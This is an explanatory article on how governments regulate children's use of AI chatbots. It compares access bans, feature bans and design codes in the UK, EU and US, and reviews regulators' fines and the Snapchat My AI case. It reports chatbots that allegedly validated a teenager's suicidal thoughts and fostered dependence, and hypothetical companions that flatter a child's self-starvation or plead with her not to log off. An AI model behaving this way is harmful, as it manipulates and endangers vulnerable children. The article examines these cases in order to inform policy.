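# Design rules or access bans: regulating AI used by children

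## What is the difference between barring children from AI and changing how it treats them?

An AI chatbot is a program that people can talk to in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a system that has learned from enormous amounts of text to write a new reply each time. Children use both general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, which answer on almost any subject, and companion chatbots, which companies make or people use for friendship, romance or emotional support.

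Governments that want to protect children can keep them out, as Australia did in December 2025 when it barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms. Alternatively, they can let children in and require companies to treat them differently from adults. The UK did this with its Children's Code, a set of standards for online services that children are likely to use, which covers matters such as privacy settings and the use of children's data. Neither measure was designed chiefly for chatbots, unlike the laws New York and California passed in 2026.

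### How many children use chatbots, and for what

The most recent British figures come from *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September 2026. Of the children who go online, 81% said they had used a chatbot in the past six months, compared with 64% of 2,081 adults in Great Britain.

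Ofcom also asked what the children used chatbots for, allowing more than one answer. Of those who used them, 53% named schoolwork or homework and 9% named company or someone to talk to, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an account of the survey by the Irish online-safety group Children of the Digital Age. According to a Bengali-language report by the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026), 54% used chatbots to ask questions and explore their interests, and 35% of child users did so daily. Slightly more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had taken part in roleplay, which included asking the chatbot to act like a person.

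The 9% comes to about 7% of all the online children in the sample, and it counts those who would say they wanted company. A child who asks a chatbot why a friend has stopped speaking to her may not describe it that way. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 children by Internet Matters, a British non-profit, 35% of those who used chatbots said that talking to one was like talking to a friend. Roleplay, on the other hand, may be just play, and none of these figures measures harm.

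The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,211 American children aged 9 to 17. It found that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 77% of teenagers had used an AI chatbot or companion. The companies behind the most popular chatbots already bar children under 13 in their official rules, but a large share of those children use the products anyway.

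### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Two deaths have shaped the American debate. One was that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleges that a chatbot drew her son into an emotional and sexualised relationship, that the company designed its product to make young users dependent on it, and that it failed to act when he wrote about suicide. The company contested the suit. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no trial has tested the allegations.

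Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, that August. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information related to self-harm (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026, *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth*). They say he first used it for schoolwork. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot urged him many times to seek help. Other families have brought similar claims against the company (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*).

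A law that barred minors from companion services would have covered Character.AI, the companion service that Setzer used. It would have covered ChatGPT, the general-purpose assistant that Raine used, only if it defined "companion" broadly enough.

### Access bans, design mandates and feature bans

An access ban prohibits a service from letting people under a set age use it or hold an account. A design mandate lets children use the service but requires the company to build or set it up in certain ways for them. A feature ban prohibits the company from offering children particular features but leaves the rest of the service open to them.

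A chatbot's memory shows how much barring children from AI differs in practice from changing how it treats them. Many chatbots save notes from past conversations and use them in new ones. If a 14-year-old writes on Monday that her best friend is ignoring her, the chatbot may ask about the friend on Thursday. That can make the chatbot feel like someone who cares, and it gives the company an intimate record of her life. Memory also lets the chatbot continue helping her with fractions from where they stopped.

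An access ban requires the company to identify under-age users and turn them away, but not to change the product's memory. The 14-year-old loses help with fractions as well as conversations about her friend. If she gets past the age check, she uses the adult product with its memory fully on.

A feature ban makes the company switch off the AI's memory for minors. A child can still use her AI tutor, but it remembers nothing from earlier sessions, so it cannot connect a worrying remark tonight with one she made last week.

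A design mandate requires more work from the company's engineers and the regulator than an access ban does. The law might require the company to keep the AI's memory off until the child turns it on, let the child see and delete what is stored, and keep that information out of profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict or judge a person's interests, behaviour or traits. The regulator then has to judge whether the company has done this well.

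| Rule | What it could require for memory | Who must act | What a 14-year-old still gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access ban | Nothing; the rule concerns who may enter | The company, by checking ages and refusing accounts | Nothing, unless she gets past the check |
| Feature ban | No memory for minors | The company, by switching the feature off for them | A chatbot that starts afresh each time |
| Design mandate | Memory off at first, visible, erasable, and not used for profiling | The company, by rebuilding the feature; the regulator, by judging the result | A chatbot with memory, on stricter terms |

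Design mandates, feature bans and access bans can overlap. A law that fixes only a feature's default setting, meaning how it is set before the user changes anything, is a design mandate. If the child cannot change the setting, the law amounts to a feature ban. A feature ban can in turn become an access ban when the feature is most of the product. For example, a companion app that may not offer minors a lasting character has little left to offer them.

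Companies can also respond to a rule about how they treat children by barring them. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 required services to get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The law did not require services to exclude children, but *Children Are Not the Enemy* (Ramokapane, Huan and colleagues, 2026) describes how many platforms found it simpler to exclude under-13s and rely on the age users typed in. Brazil's Digital Statute of Children and Adolescents, in force since March 2026, explicitly combines the two kinds of rule. Under-16s may have social media accounts if the accounts are linked to a guardian's, and companies must verify ages to keep under-18s away from inappropriate content.

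Ramokapane and colleagues want governments to rely much less on exclusion. They argue that bans treat the child's presence as the source of risk, when the source is the system's design. They also argue that exclusion has drawbacks that people tend to overlook when they hear stories of severe harm. Their example is Mats Steen, a Norwegian man with a muscle-wasting disease. After he died in 2014, his parents learned that he had found close friends through the online game *World of Warcraft*. The example applies only partly to chatbots, since Steen's friends were people. A child who loses access to a chatbot loses a tutor, a source of answers or a pastime, and perhaps a comfort, but not a community. Ramokapane and colleagues also accept that some services are for adults and should keep children out.

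The case for barring children from AI rests largely on doubts about whether redesign works. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 empirical studies of young people and AI, and found that for most of the risks researchers had identified, the safeguards existed only as proposals. Few had been built, and fewer had been evaluated. They cite a 2025 test of moderation systems on young people's conversations with AI, in which the best system missed roughly one risky interaction in three, and evaluations in which companion chatbots responded inappropriately to nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises. These findings are strong reasons not to rely on a company's assurance that its teenage version is safe, but weaker reasons for a ban, because a ban does nothing for the children who get round it. Much of the dispute is about how many children a ban keeps out and how much safer a redesigned chatbot is for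 those who still use it.

### Why chatbots are harder to classify than social media

A social media platform or a pornography site holds material that exists before any child visits, so regulators can sort, label and count it. More than 20 US states require age checks on pornographic websites, mostly where at least about a third of the content is pornographic. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) points out that such a threshold is meaningless for a chatbot, which has no existing body of content. A chatbot generates each reply on the spot and can answer the same question differently each time.

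Purpose is just as hard to pin down. A pupil might ask an assistant for help with a maths problem at four o'clock, then tell it at midnight, in the same window, that she feels left out at school. She has used one product as both a tutor and a confidant. A law that defines companion chatbots by how companies market them would not cover the midnight conversation. Defining them by capability would cover nearly every assistant, so a ban would also block the homework help. Legislators can instead regulate how any chatbot behaves, and New York's 2026 law sets out to define which chatbot behaviour is unsafe for minors.

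Sorting chatbots by technical features also produces odd results. The UK's Online Safety Act, which makes online services responsible for protecting users from certain harms, does not cover every chatbot. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, as it stood in June 2026, placed a chatbot outside the Act if it let people interact only with the chatbot, did not search multiple websites or databases, and could not generate pornography. A private companion app could meet all three conditions, but an assistant that searches the web for a school project would fail the second.

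The distinction between companions and assistants still has some use. In 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, ran 180 test conversations with ten AI systems to see whether they challenged antisemitic, misogynist and anti-migrant views. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) reports that, among mainstream systems, companions posed greater risks than general-purpose assistants. Replies also grew riskier as conversations went on. But only three of the ten systems were companions, no conversation ran past ten prompts, and the researchers did not observe children. The result supports closer scrutiny of companion apps, but it does not show that assistants are safe.

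Legislators who let children use AI can regulate how it treats them in several ways. Tech Policy Press describes separate versions for different ages, a single product that filters its replies by the user's verified age, and general duties to test for and reduce risks. But teenagers may abandon a version they find inferior for a less regulated one, filters sometimes fail, and duties to reduce risk can be too vague to enforce.

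### Where a chatbot's behaviour is set

Any of these rules requires a company to change how its product works, which it can do in four places. In a hypothetical case, a companion app sends a 14-year-old a notification at 11.40 pm saying that her character misses her. She opens the app and writes that she ought to sleep. The character asks her to stay and mentions how sad she was about her friend yesterday.

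**Training** shapes a model's general tendencies but does not install fixed rules. Developers first train the model to predict text, then train it further on examples and ratings of good replies. This can produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts or their interests. Changes to training reach every user, including a child whom the company has mistaken for an adult, but they take time and their effects are hard to predict.

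**The operator's standing instructions** gave the chatbot its character. The operator is the company that offers the chatbot to the public. Its instructions are text that the model receives before the conversation starts, and users usually can't see them. They might tell the model to play a devoted boyfriend, or to avoid romance with anyone under 18. An operator can rewrite them in minutes. Models usually follow such instructions, but not always, and they can become less reliable at following them in long conversations.

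The detail about the friend came from **memory and personal data**. The system adds saved notes, earlier messages or details such as the user's age to what the model reads before it replies. Data protection rules apply most directly here.

**The interface** brought her back to the app. It includes everything around the model: the sign-up page, notifications, the character's face and voice, time limits, parental controls and any filter that checks incoming or outgoing messages. Many nudge techniques work through the interface, steering users towards choices such as staying longer or sharing more data.

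Different companies often control a chatbot's training, instructions and app design. A small companion company may rent its model from a large developer, then write the instructions and design the app itself, with little say over the original training. If a law puts a duty on "the chatbot" without naming the responsible company, each company can blame the other.

An access ban changes only the interface, at the sign-up page. A ban on late-night notifications also changes only the interface, and an inspector could check it with a phone and a test account. A rule against encouraging self-harm affects much more of the product. The developer has to train the model to recognise the danger, the operator has to instruct it to stop playing a character when the danger appears, and the interface has to display a helpline. Memory also matters, because a remark that looks harmless by itself may look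 different beside what a child wrote the day before, and a ban on memory features would remove that record.

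## What do children's design codes require of a service?

The UK's Children's Code is about personal data, so it applies most directly to a chatbot's memory. The Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, to write the code, and services had until September 2021 to comply. Its 15 standards explain how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the general law on personal data that the UK took over from the EU, applies to services that children use. The GDPR already required companies to use personal data fairly and collect no more than they needed, but it did not spell out what that meant for children.

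Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, wrote in the foreword that the code would protect children within the digital world instead of protecting them from it. The code therefore mandates how services are designed, but companies can still exclude children.

### How binding the UK code is

The ICO cannot fine a company for breaking the code itself, because the code is not a separate law. The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022), the current text of the code, explains that the ICO and the courts must take the code into account when they decide whether a company has obeyed data protection law. A company that ignores a standard has to show in some other way that it used children's data fairly, which will probably be harder. For serious breaches of that law, the ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In February 2026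 it fined Reddit and the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur over children's data, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

Several of the standards allow exceptions if the company can demonstrate a compelling reason. This flexibility lets the ICO apply a code from 2020 to products that hardly existed then, but it also lets companies argue for exceptions.

Parliament later strengthened the duty behind the code. Since 5 February 2026, services that children are likely to use have had to take account of "children's higher protection matters" when choosing safeguards, according to the business guide *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*. A&O Shearman's *ICO updates guidance on using children's information* lists these matters: how best to protect and support children, their weaker grasp of what can happen to their data, and their different needs at different ages.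 The ICO expects that companies that follow the code will probably meet the new duty too.

### Which services it covers

The code applies to online services "likely to be accessed by children", meaning anyone under 18, even if the services aren't aimed at them. The ICO reads "likely" as more probable than not. It considers how much the service appeals to children and what the company does to keep them out. Parliament chose the broad wording because child protection laws abroad had covered only services designed for children and missed others that children used.

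General-purpose assistants easily meet this test, since Ofcom found that most children who go online use chatbots. But the test applies to each service separately, so the code would not cover a chatbot for tax accountants. It can cover foreign companies if they offer their services to people in the UK.

A romantic companion app for adults can also fall outside the code by keeping children out. The ICO tells companies whose services are unsuitable for children to concentrate on doing this. If a significant number of children get in anyway, the company must either follow the standards or review its barriers. One standard requires companies to uphold their own published rules, including age limits, so a chatbot company that bars under-13s in its rules but does nothing to stop them would be departing from the code. The UK's design code can therefore make a company enforce its own access ban.

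The Act also excludes "preventive or counselling services". The ICO applies this exclusion to websites and apps that specifically offer children online counselling or services such as health screening, and it treats general wellbeing apps as covered by the code. A company that marketed a chatbot to teenagers as a counsellor might try to use the exclusion. If it succeeded, the code would not protect some of the most sensitive conversations a child could have.

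### The child's best interests

The first standard requires companies to make the child's best interests a primary consideration when they design a service. The phrase comes from the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. Companies can weigh other considerations too, and the child's interests include more than safety. The ICO's list of the rights at stake includes privacy, play, access to information, freedom of expression and protection from economic exploitation.

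This standard matters most when a company asks for an exception. A company that wanted a chatbot's memory on by default would need a compelling reason that took account of the child's interests. It could argue that memory helps a pupil resume her work on fractions where she left off. That is a good reason to offer the feature, but a weaker one for turning it on before she asks. The company could not justify the default by pointing to longer conversations or more subscriptions unless it showed that these also served the child.

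### What the standards would mean for a chatbot

A companion app might keep a record that a 14-year-old's friend is ignoring her. The company that runs the app should have carried out an impact assessment, a documented study of how the app uses data, how that could affect children of different ages and how to reduce the risks.

Two of the code's standards apply to the app's memory. One requires high-privacy settings by default. The other, data minimisation, lets a company collect and keep only the data it needs for the parts of a service in which a child is "actively and knowingly engaged", and requires it to give her separate choices over those parts. The app needs tonight's messages to answer her, but it doesn't need a lasting note about her friend unless she has chosen to use a memory feature, so memory should be off by default and have its own switch. The code also requires the company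 to treat anything the system infers from her messages, such as that she is lonely, as her personal data.

Training a model on a child's chats is harder to justify, because she wrote them to get a reply and the company would be using them to improve a product. The standards do not ban this, but the company would need a lawful ground for the new use and would have to show that it needed her data at all. If it relied on consent, a parent would have to give it for a child under 13. Removing her words from the model afterwards might be difficult. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO thinks developers still struggle to meet UK data protection rules because of how they train their models. By October 2026, ten developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to do so.

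If the app opens with a question about the friend because its records suggest that the child will answer, the company is profiling her. The code requires profiling to be off by default, again unless there is a compelling reason. A company may allow profiling only if it has measures to protect the child from harmful effects, particularly from being fed content that damages her health or wellbeing. According to A&O Shearman, the ICO told organisations in guidance from May 2026 to avoid profiling children "wherever possible".

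The standard on nudge techniques only forbids companies from steering children towards giving unnecessary data or weakening their privacy protections. A character breaks it by telling a child "I'd understand you better if you switched my memory on". The standard doesn't stop the character from begging her not to log off, because she loses sleep but her privacy settings stay the same.

The ICO would have to rely mainly on the standard against detrimental use to regulate late notifications, streaks and appeals to stay. This standard forbids companies to use children's data in ways "shown to be detrimental to their wellbeing", or in ways that breach industry codes, other regulations or government advice. A streak, which counts the days in a row that a child has opened an app, depends on a log of her visits. A notification timed for 11.40 pm may depend on a record of when she usually responds.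 Both use her data, but the ICO would still need evidence that the use does harm. An appeal to stay that mentions her friend also uses her data, though a plain "please don't go" uses almost none.

Companies have nevertheless changed some of these features. 5Rights' *Five years of the Children's Code* credits the code with pushing them to switch off notifications overnight and make children's accounts private by default. 5Rights campaigns for a stronger code, so it has an interest in showing that the code works. But it also cites research by Steve Wood at the London School of Economics, which found some companies moving away from built-in protections and towards tools that children or parents must switch on themselves.

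If the app lets a mother read her daughter's conversations, the company must give the girl an obvious sign that someone is monitoring her. She may then write less about what is troubling her, but she will know that the conversations are not private. The code does not prevent a company from processing data to protect children from harm, provided that the processing is fair, proportionate and otherwise lawful. A company could therefore keep a limited record to detect signs of self-harm across several days while leaving the character's memory off.

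Companies can either apply the standards to all users or establish which users are children, with a degree of certainty that matches the risk. The ICO's *FAQs on the 15 standards of the Children's code* explains that for privacy defaults and profiling, they need to know only whether a user is under 18. For explanations, parental controls and nudges, the code recommends different designs for different age ranges. For example, a nine-year-old and a 16-year-old could have the same memory setting but would need different explanations of what it does.

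### Why a data code does not stop a harmful reply

The company could follow all these rules, turning off memory and profiling, sending no notifications at night, and completing the impact assessment. Its chatbot could still congratulate the girl on her willpower when she writes that she has stopped eating lunch.

A lawyer could argue that this reply breaks the code. The girl's message is personal data, the system processed it to produce the reply, and the reply harmed her, so the company used her data to her detriment. The best-interests standard, which covers the design of the whole service, adds some support. But the argument stretches rules about handling data to cover the content of the system's replies. The model might have congratulated any user who typed the same sentence, even one the company knew nothing about. Deleting the girl's data would not make the model's next reply safer;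 the company would have to change the model's training or instructions, or filter its messages.

Data protection rules do more to prevent harms that depend on what the company knows about a child. 5Rights' *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* argues that without data protection, AI services can profile and manipulate children and encourage emotional dependence. This is persuasive for AI companions, which can do these things more easily if they remember what a child has confided. It is much less persuasive for bad advice about food, drugs or self-harm, which a chatbot can give without knowing anything about the child.

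In the UK, the Online Safety Act contains the rules on harmful content, but under Ofcom's guidance as of June 2026, some private companion apps fell outside the Act. If a girl told such an app's chatbot about a problem with her friend, the company would be accountable to the ICO for storing what she said, but not to Ofcom for what the chatbot told her to do about it.

The ICO had not revised the code for AI by mid-2026. In May 2026 it changed separate guidance on children's data. A&O Shearman expected revisions to the code later, which the ICO would have to lay before Parliament. New regulations require the ICO to write a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making, including good practice on children's data. That code could settle questions such as when a company may train on a child's chats. But like the existing code, it will be about data protection, so it is unlikely to set detailed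 rules for what a chatbot may tell a child. 5Rights argues that the existing standards already apply to AI and that the ICO should enforce all 15, which would help with memory and profiling sooner than a new code could.

### What the EU guidelines add on chatbots

The EU imposes a broader duty. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, requires platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. Because the duty includes safety, regulators do not have to show that a company misused data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) describe what it expects and explicitly cover AI chatbots.

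According to the guidelines, a platform should assess the risks of an AI feature before making it available to minors. A chatbot should not turn on automatically, and children should be able to turn it off easily. The platform should not display it prominently, place it among a child's friends or suggest it as a contact. Throughout the conversation, children should be able to access a warning that talking to an AI differs from talking to a person and that its answers may be wrong. The chatbot must not steer children towards purchases. Platforms should also review their risks at least once a year and whenever they make a significant change, such as adding generative AI tools.

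The Commission also asks for less proof of harm than the UK code's detrimental-use standard does. If there is a reasonable indication that a feature puts children at risk, platforms should act until evidence shows that it is not harmful. Companion chatbots are so new that almost no long-term studies of them exist, so this difference could decide whether a regulator acts now or in several years.

The guidelines also mix different kinds of rule. They advise platforms to consider removing some features from minors' accounts, which would amount to a feature ban, and they recommend age verification to keep minors away from pornography and gambling. But age limits are meant to supplement safer design, never to replace it.

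The weakness of the European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors is their scope. The Digital Services Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public. A chatbot built into a social network is part of such a platform. An app in which a child talks privately to a single character probably is not, though one that lets users publish characters for others comes closer. Article 19 of the Act also exempts most companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million, which would include many small companion developers. Following the guidelines is voluntary, as the Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors* (2025) notes, although the Commission will use them to judge whether platforms comply with Article 28.

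### Vermont, Nebraska and EPIC's model code

American states have borrowed the idea of a design code but have written their codes mostly for social media. Nebraska's amended code, in force since 17 July 2026, gives under-18s control over how they interact with online services and sets rules for handling their data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act*. This policy tracker classifies the law under platforms for user-generated content, a category that fits a social network better than a private chatbot.

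The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, used Vermont's code as the basis for a model law that any state can copy. Both restrict the collection of unnecessary data and the use of children's data to personalise feeds, but EPIC (2026) explains in its notes to the model where it thought Vermont's code fell short. The code's default privacy settings apply only to social media platforms, so a companion app with no public posts or friend lists would not be covered. EPIC extended the settings to other online products, banned specific features that it links to compulsive use, and barred companies from prodding users to change their settings.

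EPIC's model covers a service if minors make up at least 2% of its audience, a much more exact test than the UK's. It would prohibit companies from reusing a child's data for a new purpose, which appears to rule out training a model on chats the child wrote to get help. Its central concept is "compulsive use", meaning repetitive use that a person finds difficult to stop despite wanting to and that materially disrupts a major activity such as sleeping or learning. Before launching a feature, larger companies would have to assess whether it could cause compulsive use in minors. If it could, they would have to look for a less risky design that kept most of the benefit, an idea EPIC took from product liability law, and make that design the default. An independent auditor would check their records every year.

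The three codes differ most over features that keep a child in the conversation, and over the conversation itself.

| Chatbot feature | UK Children's Code | EU guidelines, where they apply | EPIC's model code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | No explicit rule in the 15 standards; a breach if the company uses the child's data in a way shown to harm her | Off by default, and always off during sleeping hours | Off by default, and none for minors between midnight and 6 am |
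| Streaks | As for notifications | Off by default | Banned for minors if the company intends them to induce compulsive use |
| Appeals not to leave | A breach only if they use her data harmfully or press her to weaken her privacy | No persuasive features aimed mainly at engagement | Unclear; depends on whether an appeal counts as a feature or as text |
| Harmful replies | Covered only indirectly | The chatbot should be safe for children, with few details of what that means | Outside the rules on design features |

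The uncertainty about appeals arises because EPIC's model regulates "design features", such as notifications, rewards and the user interface, but excludes "media", which it defines as text, images, video and audio recordings. EPIC drew this line so that the law could survive free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. The line is fairly clear on a social network, where users write the posts and the company builds the feed, but less clear for a chatbot, because the company's own product generates the text. If a companion chatbot responds with a plea to stay whenever a child tries to leave, a regulator could call the plea a feature for prolonging use, and the company could reply that it is text and therefore excluded as media.

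California's legislature also chose to regulate features in 2026. A.B. 1709 began as a complete ban on young people's access to social media. EPIC (2026), which lobbied for the change, reports that legislators turned it into a ban on offering addictive design features to under-16s. The bill they passed was still limited to social media.

EPIC relies on a separate model law for chatbots, the People-First Chatbot Bill, which it wrote with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. According to EPIC (2026), Kansas legislators introduced both of its models as separate bills in February 2026.

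## How have design duties been enforced?

The ICO has enforced the UK's rules on children's data mainly against platforms that let in children under 13. It has fined TikTok, Reddit and MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur, but none of those fines was for a nudge technique or a default setting. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large foreign platforms for the whole EU, has imposed much bigger fines on Instagram and TikTok, mostly over default settings. The ICO also investigated a chatbot, Snapchat's My AI, but closed the case without a fine.

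| Date | Company and regulator | Sum | Breach found | Change ordered | Appeal or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Instagram, Ireland | €405 million | Children's accounts public by default; contact details on display | Bring the use of children's data into line with the law | Meta, Instagram's owner, said it would appeal |
| April 2023 | TikTok, UK | £12.7 million | Use of under-13s' data without a parent's consent; unclear information for users | None | TikTok dropped its appeal in September 2026 and agreed to pay |
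| September 2023 | TikTok, Ireland | €345 million | Children's accounts public by default; designs that steered them towards less privacy | Comply within three months | TikTok appealed |
| May 2024 | Snap (My AI), UK | None | None, after Snap rewrote its impact assessment | None | Case closed |
| February 2026 | MediaLab (Imgur), UK | £247,590 | Unlawful use of under-13s' data; no impact assessment | None | Imgur had left the UK in September 2025 |
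| February 2026 | Reddit, UK | £14,472,500 | Unlawful use of under-13s' data; no impact assessment covering children | None, but the ICO is still reviewing its age checks | Reddit withdrew its appeal in December 2026 and must pay |

The ICO's fines did not require any changes because a penalty notice only obliges a company to pay. The ICO has to issue a separate enforcement notice to make a company stop using data or change how it uses it. It proposed such a notice to Snap, Snapchat's owner, but later decided that it had no grounds to issue one. The Irish regulator combined its fines with orders to comply.

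### How a missing age check makes data use unlawful

A company that relies on parental consent to use the data of a child under 13 must make reasonable efforts to confirm that the consent came from a parent. It cannot do that if it doesn't know which users are under 13.

MediaLab's terms allowed under-13s to use Imgur if a parent supervised them, and the company told the ICO that it relied on consent. But it never asked users their age and had no way to get a parent's agreement, according to the ICO's *Penalty Notice to MediaLab.AI, Inc* (2026). When the ICO asked how many under-age accounts MediaLab had removed in the previous 12 months, the company answered "None". The ICO estimated that between about 46,000 and 96,000 under-13s in the UK used Imgur in the years 2021 to 2023.

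Two-thirds of MediaLab's fine, £165,375, was for using these children's data unlawfully. The other £82,215 was for failing to carry out an impact assessment for all users under 18. So the ICO also punishes companies for neglecting a duty that applies to teenagers. But that duty is to study a design's risks, and a company can meet it without changing the design much.

Reddit's terms barred under-13s, but the company did not check anyone's age until July 2025, according to the ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children’s privacy failures* (2026). It allowed 13- to 17-year-olds, but before January 2025 it had not assessed the risks of using their data. The ICO's *Reddit, Inc* (2026), its record of the penalty, lists the same legal provisions as the MediaLab notice, though Reddit's fine was about 58 times as large. The ICO says it considered the number of children affected, the potential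 harm, how long the failings lasted and Reddit's worldwide turnover.

Reddit now verifies ages before it shows mature content, but it asks people opening an account only to state their age. The ICO has told the company that children can easily get round the sign-up check. Wraight (2026) reports in *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn* that Reddit must pay the fine in full, but the payment does not settle whether its present checks are good enough. The company still disagrees with the decision, according to Smalley (2026) in *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*.

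Between May 2018 and July 2020, the period covered by its £12.7m child privacy fine, TikTok asked for a date of birth and turned away anyone who gave an age under 13, but many children gave a false date. The ICO found that TikTok had unlawfully used the data of more than 1.4 million under-13s, as Harris-Davison (2026) reports in *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine*.

TikTok argued that it had used the data for artistic purposes, because its users were making and sharing videos. UK law gives such uses extra protection, so if TikTok was right, the ICO would have needed a court's permission before fining it. The Upper Tribunal rejected the argument in August 2026 in *TikTok -v- Information Commissioner* (2026). The tribunal held that the purpose of the data use must itself be artistic, and that helping others spread artistic material is not enough.

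A companion app could try the same defence by describing its roleplay as fiction. Its case would be a little stronger than TikTok's, because it uses a child's messages to write the story. But the defence would hardly cover using those messages to choose advertisements or time notifications.

The tribunal ruled only on this preliminary point and sent the rest of the case back to a lower tribunal. TikTok then dropped its appeal and agreed to pay, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026). This was more than six years after the conduct at issue ended. A month earlier, TikTok had agreed to pay far more in a separate case, as the Irish Examiner reported in *TikTok reaches £293m settlement over alleged breach of children’s privacy* (2026).

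Because TikTok and Reddit both abandoned their appeals, neither case produced a ruling on the ICO's main argument, that a company with weak age checks has no lawful ground for using under-13s' data. The argument would apply readily to the popular chatbots whose terms bar under-13s. A chatbot company that relied on the age users typed in would be in much the same position as Reddit.

In these cases the ICO used data protection law to enforce age limits. MediaLab and Reddit could have addressed the main complaint by keeping younger children out, without changing anything for the teenagers who stayed.

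### Nudges, profiling and default settings

None of the three British fines was based on a finding that a company nudged children or profiled children it was allowed to admit. The ICO found that TikTok had used under-13s' data to track and profile them, as Harris-Davison reports, and this was part of why the ICO thought the children were at risk, but the legal fault was the missing parental consent. The MediaLab notice describes how Imgur could share users' details, including a scrambled form of their email addresses, with a company that helps advertisers recognise people across devices, but it contains no separate finding of a breach over this.

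The TikTok fine is also weak evidence of how the ICO enforces the Children's Code, because the conduct ended before the code took effect in September 2020. The 5Rights Foundation's *UK Information Commissioner issues first financial penalty under the Children’s Code* calls the MediaLab fine the first under the code and "long-overdue". The fine came more than four years after the deadline for companies to comply. The ICO had identified social media as a high-risk sector in May 2021 but did not write to MediaLab about Imgur's age checks until August 2024.

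The Irish regulator dealt directly with design. Instagram had made the accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds public by default and had let children open business accounts that displayed their phone numbers or email addresses. TikTok had also made children's accounts public by default. Its sign-up and video-posting screens steered children towards the less private choice, a kind of nudge the UK code forbids. TikTok also let an adult link an account to a child's without checking that the adult was a parent or guardian.

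The British case against TikTok covers the company's conduct up to 28 July 2020, and the Irish case begins three days later. The app can hardly have changed much in between. The regulators fined TikTok for different things because the ICO examined who got onto the app, while the Irish regulator mostly examined the settings children had once they were on it.

The ICO could have brought a similar case. The Irish regulator relied on the GDPR's general rules, including the duty to protect data by design and by default, and the UK's version of the GDPR contains the same duty. The British fines were not based on that duty, more because of the cases the ICO chose than because of any gap in the law.

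Large fines for bad defaults arrive late. TikTok made under-16s' accounts private by default in January 2021, more than two and a half years before the Irish fine. Instagram began doing the same for new teenage users that July, over a year before its own fine. The fines did not cause these changes, though they may still deter other companies.

Profiling is harder to investigate than a missing age check. A regulator can spot a missing age check by reading a company's terms and opening a test account, but it needs the company's internal documents to find out how a recommender system uses a 15-year-old's viewing history. In February 2025 the ICO opened an investigation into how TikTok's recommender system uses the data of 13- to 17-year-olds, and it formally demanded information. TikTok appealed against the demand, again arguing that it used the data for artistic and similar purposes. It did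 not have to hand anything over while the appeal was pending, according to the ICO's *Children’s Code Strategy progress update* (2025).

The Upper Tribunal's ruling on the fine weakened that argument. The News International reported in September 2026 that TikTok had dropped its appeal against the demand for information, but the report conflates that appeal with the one against the fine, so it is weak evidence that the investigation can now go ahead.

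### The investigation of Snapchat's My AI

My AI was an early test of the ICO's approach to a chatbot used by children. Snap launched it for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and gave it to all UK users on 19 April. While only subscribers had it, 13- to 17-year-olds made up about 35% of its daily users.

The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes how Snap's chatbot handled a child's message. Snap sent the message to OpenAI along with earlier messages, an indication of whether the user was under 18 and, if the user had shared it, the city. OpenAI's model then wrote the reply. Snap stored summaries of past conversations so that the chatbot could "remember" facts about the user. It also scanned messages for signs that the user might want to buy something. If it found any, it sent the message and the user's age band to Microsoft, which supplied an advertisement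 for the reply.

The ICO first met Snap about its chatbot, My AI, the day after the full launch. Snap declined to share its impact assessment, so the ICO issued a formal demand in May. In October the ICO reached the provisional view that Snap had not properly described what the system did with data, considered how generative AI changed the data it handled, or assessed the risks to teenagers, including those of targeted marketing. It proposed to stop Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until Snap produced an adequate assessment.

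Snap delivered a new version less than seven weeks later, and the ICO accepted it in May 2024. Snap seems to have responded much faster to the threat of having to switch off a product in the UK than TikTok did to the threat of a fine, though Snap only had to improve a document and the safeguards it described.

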